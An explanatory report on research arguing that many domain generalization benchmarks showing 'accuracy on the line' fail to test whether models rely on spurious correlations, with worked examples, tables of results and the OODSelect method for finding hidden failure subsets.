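# Olawale Salaudeen on whether domain generalization benchmarks with "accuracy on the line" are misspecified

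## What is accuracy on the line, and why did it seem reassuring?

Accuracy on the line is a pattern that machine-learning researchers have found when they compare many models on the same task. Models that score higher on data like their training data also score higher on data from a different source, and the two scores, suitably scaled, fall close to a straight line. This seemed reassuring because researchers had long worried that models succeed by learning shortcuts that fail when the setting changes, and such failures should make accuracy in a familiar setting a poor predictor of accuracy in an unfamiliar one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the worry is still justified, because many of the benchmarks (shared datasets for comparing models) behind the pattern do not test for these shortcuts.

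### Shortcuts and unfamiliar data

A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital, one wildlife camera or one style of drawing. Data from the training domains is in-distribution (ID), and data from any other domain is out-of-distribution (OOD). Domain generalization means training a model on some domains so that it works on domains it has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the problem formally: a model is trained on labeled examples from several domains and tested on another, with no data from the test domain available in advance, not even unlabeled examples. Every method therefore has to assume that something about the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same across domains, and no one can check that assumption beforehand.

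Ordinary training does nothing special to deal with this. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a search for the model f with the smallest average error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example. Relying on a feature can lower this average even if the feature doesn't help on other data. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps on ID data but can weaken or reverse on other data.

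The usual example of a shortcut comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which describes a network trained to tell cows from camels on photographs where most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reduces its training error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Suppose, for illustration, that the background matches the animal in 80% of ID pictures and 20% of OOD pictures. A model that uses only the background scores 80% on ID data and 20% on OOD data. A second model uses the animal's shape and scores 75% on both, which is 5 points lower on ID data but 55 points higher on OOD data. So when shortcuts matter and their correlation with the label reverses in the new setting, the model that does better on familiar data should often do worse on unfamiliar data.

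In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and one of Salaudeen's co-authors, describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

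### How researchers draw the line

The pattern takes its name from Miller, Taori and colleagues' *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They train many models on one source, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimization method. They test each model on held-out data from the training source (ID) and on data from a second source (OOD). Each model is then plotted as a point on a scatter plot, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

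Before fitting a line, they transform the accuracies on both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Raw accuracy must stay between 0 and 1, so a linear trend in it cannot continue indefinitely, whereas transformed accuracy has no limits. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 97.7% becomes roughly 2. A rise from 90% to 95% is almost three times as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 55%, which fits the common experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain. The data followed a line much more closely on this scale than on the raw one.

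The study made about 100,000 test-set evaluations of more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to the convolutional networks of the day. Miller and colleagues report how well each line fits as R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that every model falls exactly on the line.

| Training data | What differs in the OOD data | R² | Models |
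|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in nearly the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in nearly the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst-performing region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Different lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
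| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife photos), models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The high ImageNet figure is less surprising than the FMoW-WILDS one, because ImageNet-V2 was designed to copy the original. FMoW-WILDS is a harder test of the trend. Its training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and a model's score is its accuracy in the region where it performs worst. Similarity between the two test sets can't easily explain a fit of 0.984 there. The trend is looser for the wildlife models trained from scratch, at 0.536, than in the other rows.

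In most of these comparisons, the line runs below the diagonal, so OOD accuracy is lower than ID accuracy by a predictable amount. Older theoretical guarantees were much weaker. They bounded the gap between the two accuracies by some distance between the two distributions, so a model's OOD accuracy could still fall anywhere in a wide range. Miller and colleagues also found that changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

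### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of the effect, and its main assumption matters later. The model has two classes, labeled +1 and −1, whose examples follow spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. The distributions are centered at μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The probit transform is the inverse of Φ, so applying it to the accuracy gives θ·μ / σ‖θ‖.

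Now shift the data. The center moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread changes from σ to γσ. Substituting gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first part on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. Only the second part can scatter the models around that line. When the number of dimensions d is large, as it is with images, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the second part shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

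This argument depends on Δ being unrelated to θ. If the shift changes a feature that the models have learned to use, θ·Δ is no longer negligible, and it varies between models according to how heavily each one relies on that feature. This happens, for example, when grass stops signaling "cow". Miller and colleagues similarly note that if an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the models, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can become highly non-linear. Their model gives good reason to expect a line when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, but not when a shortcut reverses.

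### Where the line broke

The 2021 study also includes counterexamples, the most striking of which is Camelyon17-WILDS. In this dataset, models classify whether a patch of tissue from breast-cancer patients contains tumor, and the OOD patches come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance for a two-way question, to 95%. A hospital could not have used ID accuracy to choose between those models.

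Miller and colleagues tried to eliminate the scatter, but neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet worked. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the model cannot rely on their incidental features, reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. They suspected that the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital contributed, but did not establish the cause.

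Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the test images lowered R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that its values varied together across pixels as the images' values do, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with an extension of the mathematical model, which predicts a line when the shift only rescales the covariance of the data.

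The 2021 paper stated that not all distribution shifts have linear trends and that researchers should not work only on ID performance. It also described what would follow wherever the line holds. Choosing the best model for unfamiliar data would mean choosing the best one on familiar data. Any method that raises ID accuracy already moves models along the line, so a training method that claims to add robustness of its own should produce models above it.

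### Why this looked like good news

A year earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a result that supported the same conclusion. Researchers had spent a decade designing algorithms for domain generalization, many of them meant to find features whose link to the label holds in every training domain. But they had tested these algorithms under different conditions and often against weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets, using three rules for choosing each method's settings. They trained 45,900 neural networks in total.

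ERM performed about as well as the specialized methods. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, it averaged 67.0% OOD accuracy, while the specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. The best of them was CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's internal features across domains. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also outscored earlier published results on standard datasets, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, where the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Part of that lead came from a larger network, heavier augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same changes.

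Together, the two findings seemed to suggest that spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice, and that the way to get robust models is to keep improving ordinary ones. If models relied on shortcuts that failed elsewhere, those with the highest ID accuracy should often have done poorly on OOD data, but mostly they did not. Methods designed to discard unstable features should also have beaten ERM, but they did not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that people have often interpreted the line this way. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets is enough for accuracy in deployment.

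The DomainBed results themselves gave reasons for doubt. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted link between color and label, is the only one of the seven datasets where the domain changes how images map to labels. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by looking at the test domain, invariant risk minimization, the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 58.5%. Averaged over all seven datasets, that lead of nearly 12 points shrank to 0.3. Choosing settings this way does not make for a fair comparison, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say themselves, and without it the two methods tied at about 52% on Colored MNIST. Still, the specialized method could help on the dataset with a planted shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked whether these were the right datasets at all, and suggested medical images from different hospitals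 as a more realistic choice.

Other researchers then found that the relation is not always a rising line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation between ID and OOD accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with some labels deliberately wrong. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but the relation turned negative when many were. Even then, it stayed positive if training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels.

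### Salaudeen's alternative

The reassuring argument works only if the OOD data would have exposed a shortcut the models were using. If the new collection in the cow example also has matching backgrounds in 80% of its pictures, the model that looks only at the background scores 80% again and beats the shape model on both test sets. Higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy, and a method that ignores the background seems to have no benefit, but no one has tested how the models do when cows appear on sand. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many popular benchmarks have this problem. Models can learn shortcuts from the training data, but the shift from ID to OOD data does not make those shortcuts harmful, so both the line and ERM's good performance are artifacts of the choice of test data. They call such benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and derive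 conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on those correlations.

The lead author, Olawale Salaudeen, is a machine-learning researcher who works on the evaluation and reliability of AI systems. As of April 2026, his website listed a fellowship at Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, and postdoctoral posts at MIT and the Broad Institute. The argument began with a narrower question about causal representation learning, which tries to get models to represent the causes behind their data. Causal features should survive a change of setting, so success at domain generalization might be a sign that a model has found them. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argued in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference, that this sign is reliable when non-causal correlations reverse or become much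 noisier in the OOD data, and that benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive line. The three researchers and Shiny Weng posted the full paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, as a preprint on 31 March 2025 and revised it twice. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that August, and the ICLR conference lists it in the journal-paper track of its 2026 program.

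## When does a benchmark test reliance on spurious correlations?

A benchmark tests reliance on spurious correlations only if that reliance lowers a model's accuracy on the OOD data. The baseline is the domain-general predictor, the best predictor that uses only features whose link to the label is stable across domains. A benchmark is well-specified if its shift makes a model that exploits spurious correlations do worse than this predictor. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark as misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalizes well.

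The idea of a domain-general predictor comes from earlier work on causal models. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) assume that some features cause the label and others are effects of it. If the label is a disease, its symptoms are effects, and so is the chest tube that misled the collapsed-lung model. The probability of the label given its causes is the same in every domain, but the effects depend on both the label and an influence that varies between domains.

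Salaudeen and Koyejo also distinguish domain-invariant representations from domain-general ones. A representation is domain-invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every observed domain, and domain-general if that relation is the same in every domain the causal model could produce. They prove that a representation with only some of the causes can be domain-invariant without being domain-general. Nobody can list all the stable features of X-rays or photographs, so it is hard to check directly whether a representation is domain-general. A visible warning sign such as accuracy on the line would therefore be useful.

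### How far must the correlation fall?

In their 2024 workshop paper, Salaudeen and colleagues said that the non-causal correlation must reverse OOD or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. In the full paper, they derive conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A small example, invented for this report, shows how far the ratio may have to fall.

Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A stable feature and a spurious feature each follow a normal distribution with mean equal to the label and variance 1, and they are independent given the label. OOD, the mean of the spurious feature changes to r times the label. At r = 1 the distribution is unchanged, at r = 0 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at r = −1 the correlation is reversed.

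The best predictor on ID data adds the two features and predicts the sign of the sum. For label +1, the sum has mean 2 and variance 2, so the predictor's ID accuracy is Φ(2/√2), or 92.1%. Its OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + r)/√2). The domain-general predictor uses only the stable feature, and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, in every domain.

| r | OOD accuracy, sum of both features | OOD accuracy, stable feature alone | Benchmark |
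|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% | misspecified |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% | misspecified |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | well-specified |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | well-specified |

The sum falls behind only when (1 + r)/√2 < 1, or r < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. At r = 0.5, where the shortcut is half as strong, the model that uses it is 6.5 points less accurate than on ID data. That looks like a robustness problem, but the model still beats the one that ignores the shortcut. The threshold depends on how strong the two features are. If the spurious feature's mean is three times the stable one's, and the ID-optimal predictor weights the features accordingly, r must fall below 0.24. In this setup, the threshold can't exceed 0.5 for any choice of strengths.

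The signal-to-noise ratio can also fall because the noise grows. If the spurious feature keeps its mean but its variance rises to v, the sum's accuracy is Φ(2/√(1 + v)), which is below the domain-general predictor's accuracy only when v exceeds 3.

Simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) support the same conclusion. Dropping an input variable reduced error when a large shift affected that variable but increased it when the shift affected a different one. Both shifts produced the same input distribution, so no one could have told from unlabeled data which choice was right. A visible change in a benchmark's images is therefore weak evidence that a shortcut has become harmful.

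Even on a well-specified benchmark, ignoring the shortcut does not always give the best OOD score. Suppose a model adds w times the spurious feature to the stable one. Its OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + rw)/√(1 + w²)), which is highest at w = r. With r = 0.3, OOD accuracy rises from 84.1% at w = 0 to 85.2% at w = 0.3 and then falls to 82.1% at w = 1, while ID accuracy rises steadily from 84.1% to 92.1%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) makes the general point that unstable features often carry extra information about the label, so a predictor that ignores them can be suboptimal in some test domains. The domain-general predictor is a reference for stability, but a model that relies moderately on a shortcut can score higher on a particular test set.

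### Why a perfect line rules out a good test

The conflict with accuracy on the line follows from the formal definition, which Salaudeen and colleagues print in their follow-up on hidden subsets and credit to Miller and colleagues. Write I(f) for the ID accuracy of a predictor f after the probit transform, and O(f) for its OOD accuracy on the same scale. The property holds with slope a and tolerance ε if

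|I(f) − a·O(f)| ≤ ε for every predictor f.

Suppose the line rises, so a is positive. Let s be the predictor that exploits every correlation in the training data, and g the domain-general one. Spurious correlations help on ID data, so I(s) is greater than I(g). If ε is zero, every predictor lies exactly on the line, and I(f) is a times O(f). Because a is positive, s must then also do better than g on OOD data, so the benchmark is misspecified.

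Real models never fit a line exactly, so the tolerance matters. On a well-specified benchmark O(s) is less than O(g), which gives

I(s) ≤ a·O(s) + ε < a·O(g) + ε ≤ I(g) + 2ε.

A well-specified benchmark can therefore show accuracy on the line only if the ID gap between the two predictors, on the probit scale, is less than 2ε. In the example above the gap is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so a benchmark whose accuracies follow a rising line to within 0.2 can't be well-specified. Adding an intercept to the line doesn't change this bound, because the intercept cancels when one predictor's accuracy is subtracted from the other's.

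A high correlation coefficient guarantees less than a small tolerance ε. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the property implies a Pearson correlation with a magnitude of at least roughly 1 − ε/(|a|σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the transformed OOD accuracies. This standard deviation is large when the models range from poor to excellent. With a = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the correlation is at least about 0.9, but the bound still allows a gap of almost 0.2 in transformed ID accuracy, such as the one between 84.1% and 88.5%. A shortcut that adds four points of ID accuracy could therefore be harmful OOD even when the correlation is this high.

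### Which models are on the plot

The derivation requires its premise to hold for every predictor. But a study can only plot models that someone has trained, and these seldom include the domain-general predictor.

In the same example, suppose that r = 0, so that the benchmark is well-specified, and that every model in a study adds the two features together, plus its own random noise with variance τ² to represent imperfect training. On the probit scale, each model's ID accuracy is 2/√(2 + τ²) and its OOD accuracy is 1/√(2 + τ²), exactly half as much, so the models lie on a perfect rising line. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy scores 69.1% OOD, while the domain-general predictor has the same ID accuracy and scores 84.1% OOD, 15 points higher. A plot of the study's models does not show this gap. The line still rises when the correlation partly reverses. At r = −0.5, for example, OOD accuracy on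 the probit scale is a quarter of ID accuracy.

These models form a line because they all rely on the shortcut to the same relative degree and differ only in quality. A rising line is strong evidence of a misspecified benchmark when the models differ in what they rely on, and much weaker evidence when they don't. Miller and colleagues varied architecture, training length and much else, but those changes don't necessarily produce models that rely on different features.

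Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because of the models they chose. Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, the tumor dataset where Miller and colleagues had already found wide scatter. They took ten versions of one image network, DenseNet-121, whose pretraining differed only in its random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together with a penalty on similar gradients, which pushes each layer to rely on different features.

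Among ordinary models from a single pretrained network, trained for different numbers of epochs, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracies covered a narrow range, and in some cases the pattern is visible only on an enlarged plot. The pattern was obvious among the deliberately diverse models, which covered a wider range. Their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the example with r = 0.3. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, the downward trend disappeared and the points formed the vertical line that an earlier large study of Camelyon17 had reported.

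Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods and without the diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. The training epochs with the best ID accuracy on Waterbirds did not have the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are, and in their closest examination they use one dataset and retrain only the last layer. Still, this is enough to show that the shape of the plot depends on which models it includes.

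The common practice of tuning models for ID accuracy makes the problem worse. A study that discards every model with less than the best ID accuracy cannot find robustness that comes with lower ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark whose creators tuned their baselines for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. All the methods scored 98–99% on ID data, so the plot covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy. The same worry applies to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison when they chose settings using data from the training domains.

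Teney and colleagues' theory also fits the condition in the workshop paper. In their linear model, the spurious features equal the label plus noise, and only the noise differs between ID and OOD data. If the noise changes enough, adding another spurious feature lowers ID error and raises OOD error. But they use "misspecification" for a training objective that rewards ID accuracy at the expense of OOD accuracy, so that one falls as the other rises, whereas the two rise together on a benchmark that is misspecified in Salaudeen's sense.

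### When the line breaks for another reason

A benchmark without accuracy on the line can still be a poor test of reliance on spurious correlations. The label-noise experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* include a version of the FMoW satellite dataset with a planted shortcut that pairs region and label in a fixed way in 90% of the training images. In some runs, the researchers also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They trained about 400 models, varying the architecture, network width and training settings, and tested them on later images from the original dataset.

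| Planted region–label pairing | Label noise | Training data fully memorized | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Yes | No | Yes | Positive |

In a further experiment with noisy labels and no planted pairing, the correlation was almost zero. Label noise was enough to explain this result, so the missing line did not show that the dataset tested reliance on shortcuts. The third row casts doubt on the opposite inference, that a dataset with a line does not test for shortcuts. The planted pairing was strong and the OOD images came from a dataset without it, yet the line still rose. Perhaps losing the pairing did too little harm, or perhaps all the networks relied on region to a similar degree. The experiment can't settle which, because it included no domain-general predictor for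 comparison.

Label noise has this effect because a model cannot memorize a wrong label by using the features that predict the right one. It has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. In a linear setting, *Accuracy on the wrong line* gives three conditions under which this does serious damage:

- The weights on the k nuisance features that the model uses all lie between τ and M in size, so none is negligible.
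- The average shift pushes against those weights, with a strength of at least γ.
- The model's scores for the points it classifies as positive are at most τγk, so the shift can overturn them.

Then the probability that the shift overturns a positive classification is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here C is the largest of those scores and σ limits the random spread of the shift. With the rest fixed, the bound gets worse for the model as k grows. More training data can therefore lower OOD accuracy, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize, and the model spreads weight over more nuisance features. In simulations with 300 features, only one of them informative, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of training labels were flipped, but raised both when none were.

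The simulations are less relevant to benchmarks than the satellite experiments, because a benchmark has one test set for all models, while in the simulations the researchers built a separate shift for each trained model. They moved every nuisance feature 0.25 against the sign of its weight. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the relation gradually became positive again.

A clearly negative correlation is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than no correlation. In the satellite experiments, a negative correlation appeared only with the planted pairing. Salaudeen and colleagues also report that the examples models most often get wrong give a correlation near zero and seldom a negative one. Even so, the plot is an indirect test. Comparing a model that uses the shortcut with one whose training discourages it is more direct.

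Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give criteria for datasets that divide into groups, such as waterbirds on land. They wanted to explain why benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. For example, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They require that ERM do noticeably worse on some groups than others, that different methods get different scores on their worst group, and that benchmarks of similar difficulty rank methods similarly. To measure difficulty, they train one model with ERM and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups. Their statistic K is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the reweighted model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group and the probability the ERM model assigns to them. A positive K resembles the well-specified criterion,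 with the reweighted model in place of the domain-general predictor.

K was 2.39 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.01 for ImageNetBG, which is supposed to test reliance on image backgrounds. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, and ERM's accuracy hardly varied between its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues also built a control dataset of animal and plant pictures from Asia and Europe, in which the region is too hard to recognize to be a useful shortcut. It passed the first two requirements but not the third, so uneven performance across groups does not by itself show that a shortcut caused it. Computing K requires someone to label the suspected shortcut in every image, and K became less reliable when Bell and colleagues added errors to those labels.

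## What do existing benchmarks show when they are examined?

For their full paper, Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them, which they take to suggest that these datasets are misspecified. They list only a few as well-specified. Stanford HAI reports that the datasets came from two benchmark suites: DomainBed, which is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, and WILDS, which collects shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital. A rising line doesn't prove that a dataset is misspecified, because the line can also rise when all the models rely on a shortcut to the same degree.

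The audit also covered a text dataset, CivilComments, which contains about 2 million public comments from news sites. The task is to recognize toxic comments. The team found that spurious correlations are a concern here too, since a model might learn, for instance, that comments mentioning a certain religion are usually toxic. But a dataset can contain such a shortcut without testing whether models rely on it. In the follow-up on hidden subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of +0.98 between ID and OOD accuracy on a demographic split of CivilComments.

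A more direct check is to measure whether the supposedly unstable features change their relation to the label between domains. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three tabular datasets on income, public health coverage and voting. An earlier study had found that models using every available feature did better in new domains than models restricted to supposed causes of the label. In these datasets, many of the non-causal features hardly changed their relation to the label, while several supposed causes changed a lot, so using every feature carried little risk. When Machlanski and colleagues reversed the effect of the non-causal features in simulated test data, the causal model did better. They chose the three datasets with the largest gaps, so the results may not represent tabular benchmarks in general.

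Some existing benchmarks penalize shortcuts. Teney and colleagues reviewed published results and found a clear inverse pattern on three benchmarks for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task is known for its shortcuts, and the test sets differ greatly from it. Question-answering results from the same researchers, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive correlation.

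### A benchmark with a built-in reversal

Colored MNIST is the clearest case of a test that penalizes a shortcut, because its designers reversed the relationship between color and label in one domain. In the version Salaudeen and Koyejo used in 2022, a model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Each image also has one of two colors, and color matches the label in 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. Salaudeen and Koyejo trained on two domains at a time and tested on the remaining one.

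ERM scored 71.8% on the first domain, 72.8% on the second and 10.0% on the third. The third score is so low because, when that domain is held out, color matches the label in 85% of the training images. That makes color a better cue than shape, but a model that uses only color scores 10% on the third domain. When either of the other domains is held out, the training data includes the third, where the relationship between color and label is reversed. Color then matches the label in 45% or 50% of the training images, so it is almost useless and the model has to learn shape. Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method, TCRI, scored between 53% and 60% on all three domains. Its scores varied much less than ERM's but were 13 to 17 points lower on the first two domains.

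In an appendix, they added a fourth domain. Its colors match the label 70% of the time in one version and 20% of the time in the other, which they call the −80% domain. They chose each method's settings using held-out data from the test domain. The table gives ERM's accuracy on each domain after training on the other three.

| Added domain | 90% match | 80% match | Added domain itself | 10% match |
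|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% match | 72.8% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 16.3% |
| 20% match | 58.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 52.6% |

ERM's worst accuracy is 57 points below its median with the 70% domain, but less than 9 points below with the 20% domain. Some of that narrowing comes from lower accuracy elsewhere. On the 90% domain, ERM fell from 72.8% to 58.4% because most of the remaining training images now had the color reversed. Still, including a second reversed domain removed most of the catastrophic failure. Both versions contain the same shortcut, and whether a held-out domain exposes it depends on the training domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo connect this to earlier theory, in which ERM is the best worst-case choice if the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions.

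They also made reversals out of ordinary benchmark pictures. They turned PACS into a two-way task of telling urban subjects, such as houses and guitars, from non-urban ones, such as giraffes. One domain had urban cartoons and non-urban paintings, another had the styles swapped, and the third had photographs. ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% on the two domains of cartoons and paintings, worse than guessing, and 97.6% on the photographs. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM had averaged 85.7% on the original PACS, which has seven classes. On a similar rearrangement of VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, ERM scored 37.9%, 47.1% and 82.7%.

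### Searching for hidden failures

To build a reversal, a researcher has to know what the shortcut is. Nobody knows this for most X-rays or tissue slides. In the follow-up, which Salaudeen, Haoran Zhang, Kumail Alhamoud, Sara Beery and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, the researchers instead search existing OOD data for examples on which the better ID models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

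1. Train N models on the same ID data, varying architecture, pretraining and settings, and measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. Run every model on all d OOD examples and store the results in a matrix Z with N rows and d columns. Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each example an entry sⱼ in a selection vector, 1 if the subset includes it and 0 if not. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
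4. Look for the vector that makes the correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy as low as possible, for a subset of a chosen size S.

There are far too many subsets to try one by one. The researchers therefore let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the total selection moves away from S. Gradient descent can stop at a suboptimal solution, so a more strongly negative subset may exist.

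The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to compare versions of the search, and the last 20% to compute the correlations they report. Using the same models to choose the examples and compute the correlations would make chance patterns look like real ones.

### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues use "accuracy on the inverse line" to mean a correlation of −0.3 or lower. For each dataset, the table lists the largest subset they found with a correlation at or below that threshold. Pearson correlation measures how well the points fit a line, and Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the Pearson correlation on the same number of "hardest" examples, the ones that models most often misclassify.

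| Dataset | OOD examples | Pearson, all | Largest inverse subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset | Pearson, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | +0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | +0.84 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | +0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | +0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | +0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | +0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | +0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
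| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | +0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | +0.92 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | +0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 3,929 | +0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 | +0.19 |

The X-ray models decide whether an image shows any abnormality. They were trained on four collections, and the OOD images come from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which was collected at a single institution. In their main plot, the researchers report a correlation of +0.86 for all OOD images and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000, but their full list of results has −0.46 for that subset. The difference matters little because the correlation changes quickly around this size, from −0.83 at 50,000 images to −0.02 at 60,000. On Terra Incognita, the correlation is −0.77 at 1,000 images. For CivilComments, they tried no size between 25,000 and 50,000, so the largest subset with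 a negative correlation could be larger than the table shows.

Salaudeen and coauthors say their conclusions don't change with Spearman correlation. That is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but for PACS and hospital 5 the correlation changes from negative to positive. A few extreme models probably account for the negative Pearson values in those two cases.

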